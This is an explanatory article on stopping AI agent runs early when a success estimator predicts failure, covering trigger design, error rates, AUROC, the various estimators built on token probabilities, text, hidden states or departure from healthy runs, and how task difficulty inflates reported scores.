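# Stopping AI agents when their predicted chance of success falls too low

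## What does it mean to stop an agent on predicted success?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by repeatedly taking an action, reading the result and choosing its next action, until it submits an answer or reaches some limit. One attempt at a task is called a run. Many runs fail, and usually nobody finds out until the end, when the money has already been spent. Stopping on predicted success means adding a second program, called a success estimator, that reads the run so far and scores how likely it is to succeed. If the score falls too low, a rule called the trigger raises an alarm. The designer chooses in advance what happens next, such as ending the run or having a person take over.

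The idea goes back to the reject option in classification. In papers on machine character recognition published in 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow allowed a system to leave a character unidentified when its identity was too uncertain. Chow derived the cut-off from how harmful an error was relative to a rejection. That system judged each character once, whereas an estimator may score the same agent run many times as it unfolds.

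### A coding run from start to verdict

Much of the research uses coding tasks, because a computer can mark them. *SWE-bench* (2023) set the format, with 2,294 problems drawn from real GitHub issues in 12 Python projects. The agent gets the text of a bug report and a copy of the code, and has to edit the code to fix the bug. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which presented a subset of 500 tasks that software developers had screened for fairness, includes an example from the algebra library SymPy. A function called kernS crashed on the input (2*x)/(x-1), because the code read a variable before giving it a value. The test for this task calls kernS on that input and checks that the answer equals 2*x/(x-1). Other tests, which already passed before the edit, check that the edit broke nothing else. The agent sees none of these tests, and it succeeds only if all of them pass.

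In *AgentStop* (Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a few lines of reasoning and exactly one shell command at each step. The computer runs the command, and the model reads the output before writing the next one. For the kernS bug, a sensible run would search for the file that defines the function, read it, write a small script that reproduces the crash, edit the function, run the script again, try some odd inputs and submit.

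Real runs are less direct than that. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a bug in the astronomy library Astropy. The agent planned in round 1, was writing a script to reproduce the bug in round 10 and a debugging script in round 17, ran tests in rounds 23 and 28, and summarised its fix in round 31.

The agent cannot tell from this loop whether the hidden tests would pass. Its own script may run cleanly even when the fix is wrong. The hidden tests can also give the wrong verdict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently. The review found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. One task describes a single fault in a SymPy function,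 nthroot_mod, while its tests cover three. Models often fixed the described fault and still failed. A run on that task will probably fail however well the agent follows the description. An estimator trained on such verdicts learns to predict whether a run will pass the tests, even when the tests are flawed.

### Why a doomed run can be long and expensive

At every step, the software around the model sends it the whole history of the run. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers charge for. The model then reads 20,000 tokens at step 10 and 100,000 at step 50. It reads 110,000 tokens in total over a 10-step run and 2.55 million over a 50-step run, so five times as many steps require about 23 times as much reading. Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues (2025) called this effect a "token snowball" in *SWE-Effi*. Providers steeply discount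 text that the model has already processed, but Bai and colleagues found that this re-read text was still the largest cost in every phase of the work.

An agent that finds a working fix usually submits it, which ends the run. A failing agent can keep searching, re-reading files and redoing edits until it hits its limit, and the user pays for the run whether or not it succeeds. Bai and colleagues compared 100 tasks that none of their eight models solved with 230 that all eight solved. The models generally used more tokens on the unsolved tasks. GPT-5 used under half a million extra tokens per task, and Kimi-K2 used about two million extra.

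Other studies have mostly found similar results. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones across three agents, and *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that they were longer for every agent, by 14% to 112%. When Pham and colleagues ran a coding agent on a laptop, failed runs took 544 seconds on average and successful ones took 275, with energy use in about the same ratio. Fan and colleagues measured a ratio of more than four for one agent, but it ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that solved only a tenth of the tasks.

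Successful runs are sometimes longer than failed ones. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) found that successful runs of the agent OpenHands read more tokens than its failed runs. More importantly, when *Beyond Resolution Rates* compared different agents on the same task, the agents that succeeded took more steps than those that failed. Hard tasks lead to long runs whether or not the agent succeeds, so task difficulty explains part of the link between length and failure. This makes it risky to infer failure from the number of steps, as a step budget (a fixed limit on steps, tokens or dollars) in effect does.

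### The parts of a trigger

A trigger has a score, a threshold, a schedule of checks and an action. The score is the number the estimator outputs at each check. Pham and colleagues use the probability of success, while other groups use the probability of failure, which is one minus the probability of success.

The threshold can be a single number, as in *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), or a different number at each check, as in *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026). *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm only after enough bad scores have accumulated, or after several in a row.

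Schedules for checking differ just as much. Pham and colleagues check once, at a step chosen in advance. Ruan and colleagues check after each of the first six rounds and don't check again. Liang and colleagues check every three steps, starting at step 5, until the run ends.

Most experiments simply abort the run when predicted success falls too low, but the alternatives deserve more attention. Wang and colleagues restart the task from scratch and make the edits from the old attempt available to the new one. The system could also switch to another model, hand the task and its current state to a person, or let the agent finish and withhold the result.

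With an abort as the action, the whole rule fits on one line. Write p(k) for the predicted chance of success at step k, τ for the threshold and K for the set of steps that have a check. The run stops at

T = min { k in K : p(k) < τ },

the first check at which the prediction falls below the threshold, and T is infinite if that never happens. (This is the definition that Liang and colleagues use, turned round from failure to success.) Say τ is 0.20 and the checks at steps 5, 8 and 11 give 0.55, 0.31 and 0.17. The run ends at step 11. Perhaps the score would have climbed back to 0.40 by step 14, but there is no step 14.

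A run survives only if its lowest score stays at or above the threshold, so every extra check is another chance to stop a run that would have succeeded. Ruan and colleagues consider two checks that each pass 98% of the runs that would succeed. Together, the checks pass 98% of those runs if both reject the same ones, but only 96% if they reject different ones. By the same reasoning, six such checks could lose from 2% to 12%, depending on how much their rejections overlap, which can't be determined from the error rate of a single check.

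### Four outcomes, and too many names for them

A run would either succeed or fail if left alone, and the trigger either stops it or does not. To count the runs in each of the four resulting cases, researchers let every run finish, note whether it succeeded, and then replay its record to see where the trigger would have fired. Liang and colleagues did this for 213 runs on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark on which runs cost more. The counts below are for one version of their estimator.

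| | Trigger stops the run | Run finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed (144 runs) | 37 false alarms | 107 successes kept |
| Would fail (69 runs) | 35 failures caught | 34 failures missed |

The false-alarm rate is the share of would-be successes that the trigger stops, here 37 of 144, or 25.7%. Success retention is the share of would-be successes that it lets continue, 74.3%. Failure capture is the share of would-be failures that it stops, 35 of 69, or 50.7%. Because these rates treat successes and failures separately, it is easy to miss that more than half of the 72 alarms stopped runs that would have passed. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the group's main estimator stopped few runs of either kind, about 3 of 306 would-be successes and about 6 of 119 would-be failures.

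This table requires a replay. When the trigger aborts a live run, nobody learns whether that run would have succeeded, so a false alarm can't be distinguished from a caught failure. Even a replay is slightly idealised, because it records only one ending, and the same agent continuing from the same point might have ended differently.

Papers use different terms for these errors. *BAGEN* (2026), a study of whether agents can forecast what they will spend, calls a stopped success a "false abort" and a missed failure a "false continue". Liang and colleagues report the share of successes lost as a false-kill rate, Wang and colleagues as a false-positive rate, and Pham and colleagues as a drop in task utility. Some results appear instead as a fall in the overall success rate, which is a smaller number for the same loss. For example, if an agent solves two-thirds of its tasks and loses 5% of those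 successes, its overall success rate falls by 3.3 percentage points.

"Recall" has two opposite meanings in this literature. Ruan and colleagues use it for the share of eventual successes that survive every check, while Wang and colleagues use it for the share of failing runs that the monitor catches. Ruan and colleagues' main setting is 90% recall, so the trigger stops one in ten runs that would have succeeded. Wang and colleagues report 30.5% recall for one model at a target false-alarm rate of 5%. These two figures can't be compared to judge which method detects failures better, because the first is a share of successful runs and the second is a share of failing runs.

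### AUROC in five runs

All of these rates depend on the threshold. To judge an estimator without choosing one, most papers report its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a worse score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. An estimator that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every failure below every success has an AUROC of 1.0.

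Suppose an estimator scores five runs. It gives the three that succeed chances of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35, and the two that fail 0.50 and 0.20. Pairing each success with each failure makes six pairs. The success has the higher score in every pair except the one that matches 0.35 with 0.50, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores leaves it at 0.83, but a threshold of 0.40 then stops four runs instead of two. A good AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular threshold will work well.

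The definition also allows the two runs in a pair to be attempts at different tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent predictors often have reported values between 0.85 and 0.94, and argues that an estimator could reach such values largely by telling hard tasks from easy ones.

### Three reasons to stop

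The most common reason for stopping a run is to save computation. The saving depends largely on how early the run is stopped, since only computation the agent has not yet used can be saved. Liang and colleagues looked at eight failing runs on SWE-bench Verified that their trigger had correctly stopped, and in the median case 64.5% of the run's cost still lay ahead. Stopping those runs at the last step would have been equally correct but would have saved almost nothing. A false alarm ends a run that would have succeeded and wastes the computation already used.

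Stopping an agent to prevent a bad result is a different aim from stopping it to save tokens. If an agent shopping for someone is about to buy the wrong item, an alarm just before the purchase saves few tokens but is still useful because it comes before the harm. The estimator can therefore wait until it has seen nearly the whole run and has the most evidence. The length of the run also matters less, since a short run that ends in a wrong purchase is worse than a long one that ends without a purchase.

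The last reason is to get help in time, from a person or a stronger model. The alarm must come early enough for the helper to change the outcome, but late enough that there is something to look at. In principle, false alarms also do less harm here, because a person can see that the run is going fine and let it continue. The person is interrupted, but the run can still succeed. However, people may start to ignore the alarms if they are interrupted too often.

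## How is the chance of success estimated while the agent is still working?

The estimator has to score a run before its outcome is known, and almost every group trains it on finished runs. The developers let the agent finish hundreds or thousands of runs, record which ones succeeded, and cut each run off at earlier points. The part of a run before a cut is called a prefix. The developers label each prefix with the final outcome of its run and train a classifier to predict that label from the prefix. A failed run of 40 steps can supply 40 training examples, all labeled as failures, including the one that contains only the agent's first command.

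*Divergent Paths* (2026) trains its estimator on runs cut off at a random step, instead of on every prefix of each run. A run is stopped once its predicted chance of success rises above 0.9 or falls below 0.1. On two tool-use benchmarks, this ended 45% and 37% of runs early and saved 20% and 16% of all steps. The prediction was right for 84% and 90% of the runs stopped early. Some of the saving came from stopping runs that were predicted to succeed, which a trigger that only aborts likely failures would let continue.

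### What the labels get wrong

Baidya, Liang and colleagues (*When Evidence is Sparse*, 2026) describe this labelling as the standard method for early classification and accept that it is statistically valid. Suppose 100 training runs look the same to the estimator at step 10, and 60 of them go on to succeed. The prediction with the lowest average error is then 0.60, which is correct for all 100. The misleading labels cancel out as long as there are enough similar runs. But a real training set has at most a few thousand runs, and hardly any two prefixes match, so a flexible classifier can easily learn to treat a sound step as a sign of failure only because it occurred in a run that later failed.

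Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured how far such labels are from the truth. They ran a coding agent based on Qwen3.6-27B eight times on each of 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and picked 47 failed runs on tasks that the agent solved in two to six of its eight attempts. For each failed run they rebuilt the agent's computer as it stood after a given step, gave the model the history up to that point, and let it carry on with new random choices and the rest of its 100-step budget. The share of these continuations that passed the tests is an estimate of

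V(h_t) = Pr(success | history h_t, remaining budget),

which is the quantity a success estimator is supposed to predict. Each run took about 330 continuations, so this is a way to check labels and far too expensive a way to produce them.

In one failed run on the plotting library Matplotlib, 9 of 32 continuations from the end of step 5 succeeded. At step 6 the agent ran a file search that led it to the wrong class, and none of the 32 continuations from that point succeeded. Outcome labelling marks every prefix of this run as a failure, although the agent still had a better than one-in-four chance of success after step 5.

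Across the 47 runs, the largest drop in the chance of success came at a median of 28% of the way through, or about step 17 in a run of average length (61 steps). In 35 of the runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit. Only 17 runs lost at least half of their chance in a single drop, while in the other 30 it fell gradually over many steps. These positions are approximate, since the method found the exact step only 28% of the time in simulations. The labels are least accurate for the earliest prefixes, where stopping would save the most.

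One remedy is to find the step where the run went wrong and label only later prefixes as failures. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) does this for web agents, using the first critical error that the agent never corrected. This requires finding that error reliably, and Shen and colleagues give reason to doubt that people or models can do so by reading the run. They asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each coding run, then measured the chance of success before and after 95 marked steps. The chance did not drop at 64 of them. The two newest models also marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. A human annotator was more careful about successful runs, but the chance of success also did not drop at five of the ten human-marked steps that the group measured.

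Many failures may have no single step that makes success impossible. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied an agent serving simulated airline and retail customers on the benchmark τ-bench. They replayed 596 failed runs and found only 66 in which an action put the goal out of reach. In most of the others, the agent stopped or passed the customer to a human while the task was still possible.

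*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also labels prefixes by the run's final outcome, but it counts a prefix as failing only if the run ends in failure within H more steps. With H set to 3, the first 36 prefixes of a failed 40-step run count as safe. Larger values of H gave earlier warnings but noisier labels, and on some benchmarks the monitor caught fewer failures. Because a short horizon gives later warnings, it is better suited to preventing a bad final action than to saving computation.

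Baidya and colleagues let the estimator learn which moments matter. They had three language models rate every turn in failed runs from five benchmarks, and between 5% and 11% of turns were rated highly relevant to the failure. The first such turn came on average 59% to 84% of the way through the run. Shen and colleagues measured early drops, but the two results can both be true if an agent loses its chance of success early and the visible evidence appears late. The tasks also differ, since Baidya and colleagues used dialogues and simulated environments, not bug fixing.

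Their estimator gives each turn k a risk s_k and a weight π_k, with the weights adding up to 1, and predicts the outcome of a complete run as the sum of π_k · s_k. Only the sum has to match the outcome, so training can give harmless turns a weight near zero. Another network learns to approximate the weights from the prefix alone, and the system combines the result with an ordinary prefix prediction. The best accuracy rose from 0.695 to 0.813 on customer-support dialogues. The gains were much smaller on the two agent benchmarks, from 0.748 to 0.768 for agents operating simulated apps and from 0.925 to 0.946 for household tasks in a text world. For agents, then, training on the crude labels seems to reduce accuracy only modestly.

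### Token probabilities and repetition

The estimators that need the least computation use probabilities the model already produces. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible token. If it often writes tokens with a low probability, such as 0.3, that is a rough sign of uncertainty.

AgentStop, the estimator that Pham and colleagues built for agents running on a laptop, uses the ten lowest probabilities among the tokens the model wrote at each step, the number of tokens in the step, and the overlap with the previous step, which helps detect loops. The overlap is the length of the longest sequence of tokens common to both steps, divided by the length of the earlier step, so it equals 1 when the agent repeats a step word for word. By step 5, the estimator has 59 inputs: 50 probabilities, five lengths and four overlaps.

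A gradient-boosted tree model turns these numbers into a chance of success. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the trees before it. One prediction uses less than 0.01 milliwatt-hours, compared with about 3,000 for a failed coding run. Pham and colleagues train a separate model for each combination of agent, kind of task and step. AgentStop checks each run only once, so it misses an agent that passes the check at step 5 and goes wrong at step 9.

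The trees ranked runs only modestly well, with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.7, but this was enough for AgentStop to cut wasted energy by roughly 15–20% with Qwen3 models of 30 billion parameters, while losing under 5% of successes. The best reduction was 18–19% on coding tasks and just over 20% on questions that require several web documents, both with the check at step 5. On simpler questions it was about 25%, with the check at step 3 or 4. Wasted energy includes the energy used by runs that would have succeeded but were stopped, so stopping too many runs can increase the waste.

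The coding result is based on only 94 successes in 500 tasks, so a loss of under 5% means at most four successful runs. Pham and colleagues also read the savings off curves drawn by varying the threshold on the test runs. Someone who had to choose the step and the threshold in advance would probably save somewhat less.

With a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, the same features predicted no better than guessing. Pham and colleagues suggest that the larger model expresses its uncertainty more clearly. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested three open coding models on Bash, SQL and Python tasks and also found token probabilities alone to be a weak guide. The average token probability of a run gave an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.70, while a set of 48 features describing how the probabilities change over the run gave 0.58 to 0.80. This kind of estimator needs to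 be tested on the model it will supervise.

### The text of recent steps

FailFast, Wang and colleagues' monitor, is a language model that reads the run as text. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, is far smaller than the agents it supervises. Its input is the bug report, the last eight steps with the agent's reasoning, commands and results, and the most recent step that changed the code, even if that step came before those eight. The software trims this input to about 4,096 tokens.

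Wang and colleagues add three small output layers, or heads, to the model. The first predicts whether the run will succeed. The second estimates what share of the tests for the bug would pass if the agent submitted its code now, and the third estimates what share of the tests that passed before the agent changed anything would still pass. The second and third heads are meant to address the problem with outcome labels by giving each prefix targets that describe the code at that point.

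To compute those targets, the group replays the agent's commands in a fresh copy of the project and runs the hidden tests after each step. Suppose a bug has four tests and the agent's first edit makes one of them pass. The target for the bug's tests is 0 before that edit and 0.25 after it. It stays at 0.25 until another edit changes the result, and returns to 0 if the agent undoes its work. The monitor never receives these test results as input, so it can run on new tasks whose tests nobody has written.

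Training also uses pairs of prefixes. Each pair comes from one successful and one failed run of the same task, cut at about the same fraction of the run. The difficulty of the task can't help the monitor to tell the two apart, so it has to use something about the runs themselves. The full training loss is

L = BCE(s, y) + λ_f · BCE(f, g_f) + λ_p · BCE(p, g_p) + λ_r · [−log σ(s₊ − s₋)].

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target. Here y is the final outcome and s is the score for it, while f and p are the test-progress estimates, with targets g_f and g_p. In the last term, s₊ and s₋ are the scores of the successful and the failed prefix in a pair, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This term is 0.13 if the successful prefix scores 2 points higher than the failed one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points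 lower.

The final version uses λ_f = 0.5, λ_r = 0.25 and λ_p = 0, so it does not use the head for previously passing tests. Adding that head had lowered the share of failures caught at four of five false-alarm rates. The head for the bug's own tests helped most at low false-alarm rates. In an experiment on a 9-billion-parameter agent, it raised the share of failures caught from 35.5% to 41.7% at a 5% false-alarm rate, but the monitor did slightly better without it at a 25% false-alarm rate.

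While the agent is running, FailFast uses a logistic regression to combine the success score, the estimated test progress and the fraction of the step budget already used. It makes its first check at step 20 of 100. Shen and colleagues used the same agent model and software (mini-swe-agent) as FailFast, so in many of their failed runs the largest drop would have come before that first check.

Wang and colleagues collected 11 runs for each of 500 tasks, then trained monitors on 350 of the tasks and tested them on 100 others. Replacing the 0.6-billion-parameter monitor with one of 4 billion did not help. On runs by Qwen3.6-27B at a 5% false-alarm rate, the small monitor caught 30.5% of failures and the large one 25.7%. That gap is about eight of 167 failures, but the large monitor was behind at every false-alarm rate tested. On the 9-billion-parameter agent the two were closer, and the large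 one was very slightly ahead at a 25% false-alarm rate. Wang and colleagues conclude that the signal in a prefix (the run so far) is exhausted early. Having too few training runs could be part of the explanation, since going from 3 to 11 runs per task raised the share of failures caught from 49.7% to 58.1% at a 15% false-alarm rate.

Removing parts of the monitor's input reduced failure capture. At the same 15% false-alarm rate, capture fell from 58.1% to 44.9% without the recent steps and to 48.5% without the bug report. Even without the recent steps, the monitor still caught more than three-quarters as many failures as the full version, which fits the suspicion that the estimates partly reflect how hard the task is. Adding a structural summary of the whole run lowered capture slightly, to 55.1%. Doubling the window to 16 steps helped at strict settings and hurt at looser ones, which looks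 like noise.

Wang and colleagues rebuilt AgentStop to check at every step and trained it on the same runs as FailFast. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 21.0% of Qwen3.6-27B's failures, while FailFast caught 30.5%. On the 9-billion-parameter agent, AgentStop and a FailFast monitor trained only on the larger agent's runs each caught about 35% of failures. The same FailFast monitor caught 22.7% of failures on Gemini 3 Flash, a closed model.

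PrefixGuard shows that a small recurrent network can monitor an agent's text in place of a language model. Huang and colleagues convert each step into a record with fields such as the tool, its arguments and its result, then pass the record's word counts to the network, which updates its estimate after every step. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%, the network caught between 56% and 93% of failures on average, depending on the benchmark. Older log-monitoring methods sometimes caught as many, but only just before the run ended.

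Showing the prefix to a large general-purpose model and asking whether the run will fail would be simpler, but this has worked badly so far. When Huang and colleagues tried it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its rankings were no better than those of a simple anomaly detector. Naagarajan and Streif gave complete runs to a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, which called 99% of them failures. Its stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.43, slightly worse than chance. This method is also expensive, because the model has to read the run again at every check. Baidya and colleagues report that their own small monitor costs less than a thousandth as much per decision as GPT-5.2. Asking the agent for its own confidence makes the estimate depend on the agent's judgement of itself.

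### Hidden states

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, 3,584 of them in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. These hidden states are the material from which the model computes its next token, and they can contain information that never shows up in the text. A linear probe is a simple way to look for it. It multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight and adds up the results:

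Pr(failure) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the hidden state, w holds the weights and b is a constant.

Ruan and colleagues train a separate probe for each of the first six rounds. Each probe's input is the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action, taken from one layer chosen beforehand. They tested small open models in two text environments. In TextCraft, the agent must craft an item by following multi-stage recipes. In WebShop, it must search a simulated shop and buy a product that fits a request. They used 800 runs for each model in each environment and scored each probe only on tasks that were not in its training data.

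How soon the probes became useful varied widely between models and tasks. With Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, the AUROC was 0.86 after the first round. With Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, it was 0.591 after round 1, rose to 0.896 by round 3, and later passed 0.92. With Llama-3.2-3B on WebShop, the probe was close to chance for two rounds. These figures cover only the runs still going at each round. More than a third of all runs had ended within two rounds, so some of the change in AUROC over time may reflect which runs remained.

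Ruan and colleagues also built an estimator from behaviour alone. Its inputs were the average token probability in the current round and in earlier ones, the number of tokens written, the length of the history, and a count of earlier rounds whose feedback contained words such as "error" or "invalid". It was barely better than chance in the first round and became informative only around rounds 3 and 4. They then used both estimators in the same stopping procedure, a series of checks designed to keep 95% of successes. On WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden-state estimator saved 41.6% of generated tokens and the behavioural estimator saved 9.9%. On TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, the savings were 42.2% and 24.8%. Adding the behavioural features to the hidden-state probe did not improve it.

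This is good evidence that hidden states contain more information than those five features, but it doesn't show that they contain more than the text, because the behavioural estimator read nothing the agent wrote or the environment replied except the error words. A monitor like FailFast would be a fairer comparison, which Ruan and colleagues leave open. A high AUROC after one round may also reflect task difficulty, since by then the agent has read the whole task but done very little.

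Mammen and colleagues found a similar advantage for hidden states on their Bash, SQL and Python tasks. Their main probe averages the hidden states at the end of each action, compresses the result to 64 numbers and applies logistic regression. It excludes the final submit command so that it can't base its prediction on how the run ended. With the largest of the three models, the probe's AUROC was 0.81 on Bash, 0.84 on SQL and 0.71 on Python, compared with 0.74, 0.74 and 0.66 for the 48 probability features. A method that used hidden states scored best in all nine pairings of model and task, though on Bash with a DeepSeek model it was one that tracks how the states change from step to step.

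These probes scored complete runs of up to ten turns. The calculation takes under 0.05 milliseconds, so it would be fast enough to use during a run, as Mammen and colleagues argue. However, they did not test how well it predicts success from half a run, and predicting at turn 3 is harder than predicting after seeing every action.

### Departure from healthy runs

All the estimators so far need failed runs, but a one-class monitor learns only from successful ones and raises an alarm when a new run looks different from them. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes one that takes about 0.2 milliseconds per step. It represents each step by 43 numbers, of which 32 summarise the text, four describe the token probabilities, and the rest record things like action type, response time and whether there was an error.

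A recurrent network with fixed random connections processes these numbers, and a linear layer on top learns from healthy runs to predict the next step. The monitor measures surprise by how far the real step is from the prediction. A single odd step is common in healthy runs, so the monitor accumulates surprise over time:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − κ).

Here z_t is the surprise at step t, on a scale set by healthy runs, and κ is an allowance subtracted at every step. If the total starts at 0 and κ is 0.5, five steps in a row with a surprise of 1.0 raise the total to 2.5. A single such step raises it to 0.5, and a step with no surprise then returns it to 0. The monitor keeps separate totals for text, token probabilities and actions, and raises an alarm when the largest total passes a threshold that only 5% of healthy runs reach.

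Dubey reports that in a simulation, the monitor caught 71% of failures with about 5% false alarms. The simulation used no language model. A program wrote the 43 numbers for each step directly, with a built-in pattern for each type of failure, and Dubey bases no claim about real use on the result. On real runs, with the false-alarm budget held equal, the monitor caught 57% of failures by a local Qwen model and 38% by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experimenter had caused these failures on purpose, for example by corrupting tool results or sending the agent into a loop.

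The monitor did much worse on runs from another project. Its AUROC on 1,882 of them was 0.745, but at the 5% setting it caught only 4.8% of failures. Most of those runs ended within three steps of going wrong, which left little time for surprise to build up. What counts as a healthy run also depends on the agent. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on a Qwen agent and applied it to a Llama agent doing the same tasks, it raised alarms on 75% of the healthy runs and ranked runs no better than chance. Recalibrating on the Llama agent's own runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. Removing the token probabilities didn't change the AUROC, so the monitor doesn't need them.

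An agent may also solve a task in an unusual way or fail while behaving normally, so a departure from normal is an imperfect sign of a low chance of success. Dubey's monitor missed agents that quietly stopped early, and it could not detect plausible but wrong numbers. Simple checks written for the task did better on some of these failures. On one set of runs, recomputing the agent's stated total from its tool results caught 60% of failures and raised no alarms on 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% of failures and raised alarms on 17% of healthy runs. Such a check requires a known rule for deriving the answer from the tool results, and this one can't run until the agent states its total.

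Naagarajan and Streif apply the one-class idea to hidden states. They compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number in the hidden state over successful runs, then score every step of a new run by its distance from that mean,

z_t = ‖(h_t − μ)/σ‖ / √d,

where d is the length of the list and σ here stands for the standard deviations. The highest z_t becomes the score of the run. On 660 τ-bench runs, of which 64 were successes, this gave an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.716 for simply counting steps. The uncertainty ranges of the two overlap. After the group removed the part of the score that transcript length could explain, 0.679 was left. As with Mammen and colleagues, the estimator scored finished runs.

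A text version of the same method was much less stable. It measured how far the agent's messages were from those in successful runs. Its AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different model played the customer, even though the agent's own model was the same. The hidden-state version stayed at about 0.8 after the same change.

### What access each estimator needs

The choice often depends on what the provider exposes. Hidden states are available only to someone who runs the model or controls the server, and even then, fast serving software normally discards them. Ruan and colleagues recovered theirs by passing finished runs through the model again. They note that the live alternative in vLLM, a common serving program, writes the states to storage and requires turning off a speed optimisation. Token probabilities are easier to get, but most closed services withhold them, so Wang and colleagues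 could not run AgentStop on Gemini 3 Flash. Pham and colleagues had to switch programs on their own laptop because Ollama, which supplied their model files, doesn't report token probabilities.

| Estimator | What it reads | Access to the agent's model | Runs needed for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentStop (Pham and colleagues) | Token probabilities, step length, repetition | Token probabilities | Successes and failures |
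| FailFast (Wang and colleagues) | Bug report and recent steps | Text only | Successes and failures, plus tests to replay |
| PrefixGuard (Huang and colleagues) | Records of every step so far | Text only | Successes and failures |
| Turn-weighting monitor (Baidya and colleagues) | The conversation or run so far | Text only | Successes and failures |
| Per-round probes (Ruan and colleagues) | Hidden state after each action | Weights, or a server that exports hidden states | Successes and failures |
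| Action probe (Mammen and colleagues) | Hidden states averaged over actions | Weights, or a server that exports hidden states | Successes and failures |
| Surprise monitor (Dubey) | Step text, tool results, timing and errors | Text and logs; token probabilities optional | Successes only, from the same agent and set-up |
| Distance from successful runs (Naagarajan and Streif) | Hidden state at each step | Weights, or a server that exports hidden states | Successes only |

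## Do the estimators recognise a failing run or only a hard task?

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use the example of two SWE-bench Verified tasks, both bugs in the web framework Django, that one coding agent attempted ten times each. The agent fixed the first bug nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives each run its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the first bug and 0.9 for the second, uses no information from the run itself. Its AUROC over all 20 runs is still 0.900, as good as that of many published estimators. Within either task its AUROC is 0.500, because all ten runs get the same score.

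This predictor would also look like a good trigger. If it stops runs when the predicted failure rate is above one half, it stops every run of the second task and none of the first. It then catches nine of the ten failures and stops only one of the ten successes. But it could have made all of these decisions before the agent took its first step, and it can't identify the one run of the second task that would succeed.

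### Same-task and cross-task pairs

The pooled AUROC is calculated over all runs together, while the within-task AUROC compares only runs of the same task by the same model. The Django example shows how the two are related. Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs. In 82 of them the two runs come from different tasks, and the predictor orders 81 of these correctly. The other 18 pairs come from the same task and are all ties, worth half a point each. The pooled AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90.

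In general,

A_pooled = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross,

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task and model, and A_cross is the AUROC over the remaining pairs. Here w is 0.18. It shrinks quickly as a benchmark grows, because each run has many more partners outside its own task than inside it. With 500 tasks and ten attempts at each, w was 0.07%, and in all the main collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured, more than 99.93% of pairs were cross-task or cross-model. If an estimator went from guessing to perfect ranking within every task, and its cross-task ranking stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.0004.

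Many benchmarks record only one run per task. In that case w is zero, and a pooled AUROC can't by itself show that an estimator has learned anything about the attempt. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) makes this point about models solving mathematics problems.

Measuring within-task AUROC requires repeated attempts at each task, and only tasks with both successes and failures count, because the measure compares the two. In the main collections, between 22% and 41% of model-task combinations had both.

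### How far difficulty alone goes

The Django predictor is a small version of what Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues call a difficulty oracle. For the pooled score, they compute the failure rate from the same model's other runs of the task, so that a run's outcome isn't used to predict itself. The table shows the oracle alongside the within-task AUROC of predictors that read the start of each run.

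| Recorded runs | Agent's model | Runs | Share that failed | Difficulty oracle, pooled | Early predictors, within task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | Three Llama 3 models | 80,036 | 83% | 0.945 | 0.517 at turn 2, 0.543 at turn 5 |
| SWE-rebench (coding) | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 52% | 0.974 | 0.494 to 0.501, turns 2 to 20 |
| LiveClawBench (assistant tasks in ten domains) | 17 models | 6,834 | 58% | 0.894 | 0.498 to 0.542 |
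| Latent Programming Horizons (coding) | Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10,000 | not reported | not reported | 0.513 and 0.509, hidden-state probes |

The oracle's within-task AUROC is 0.5 by construction. The problem also occurs outside coding. On τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated customers, the oracle's median pooled AUROC was 0.855 across 18 combinations of domain, model and configuration.

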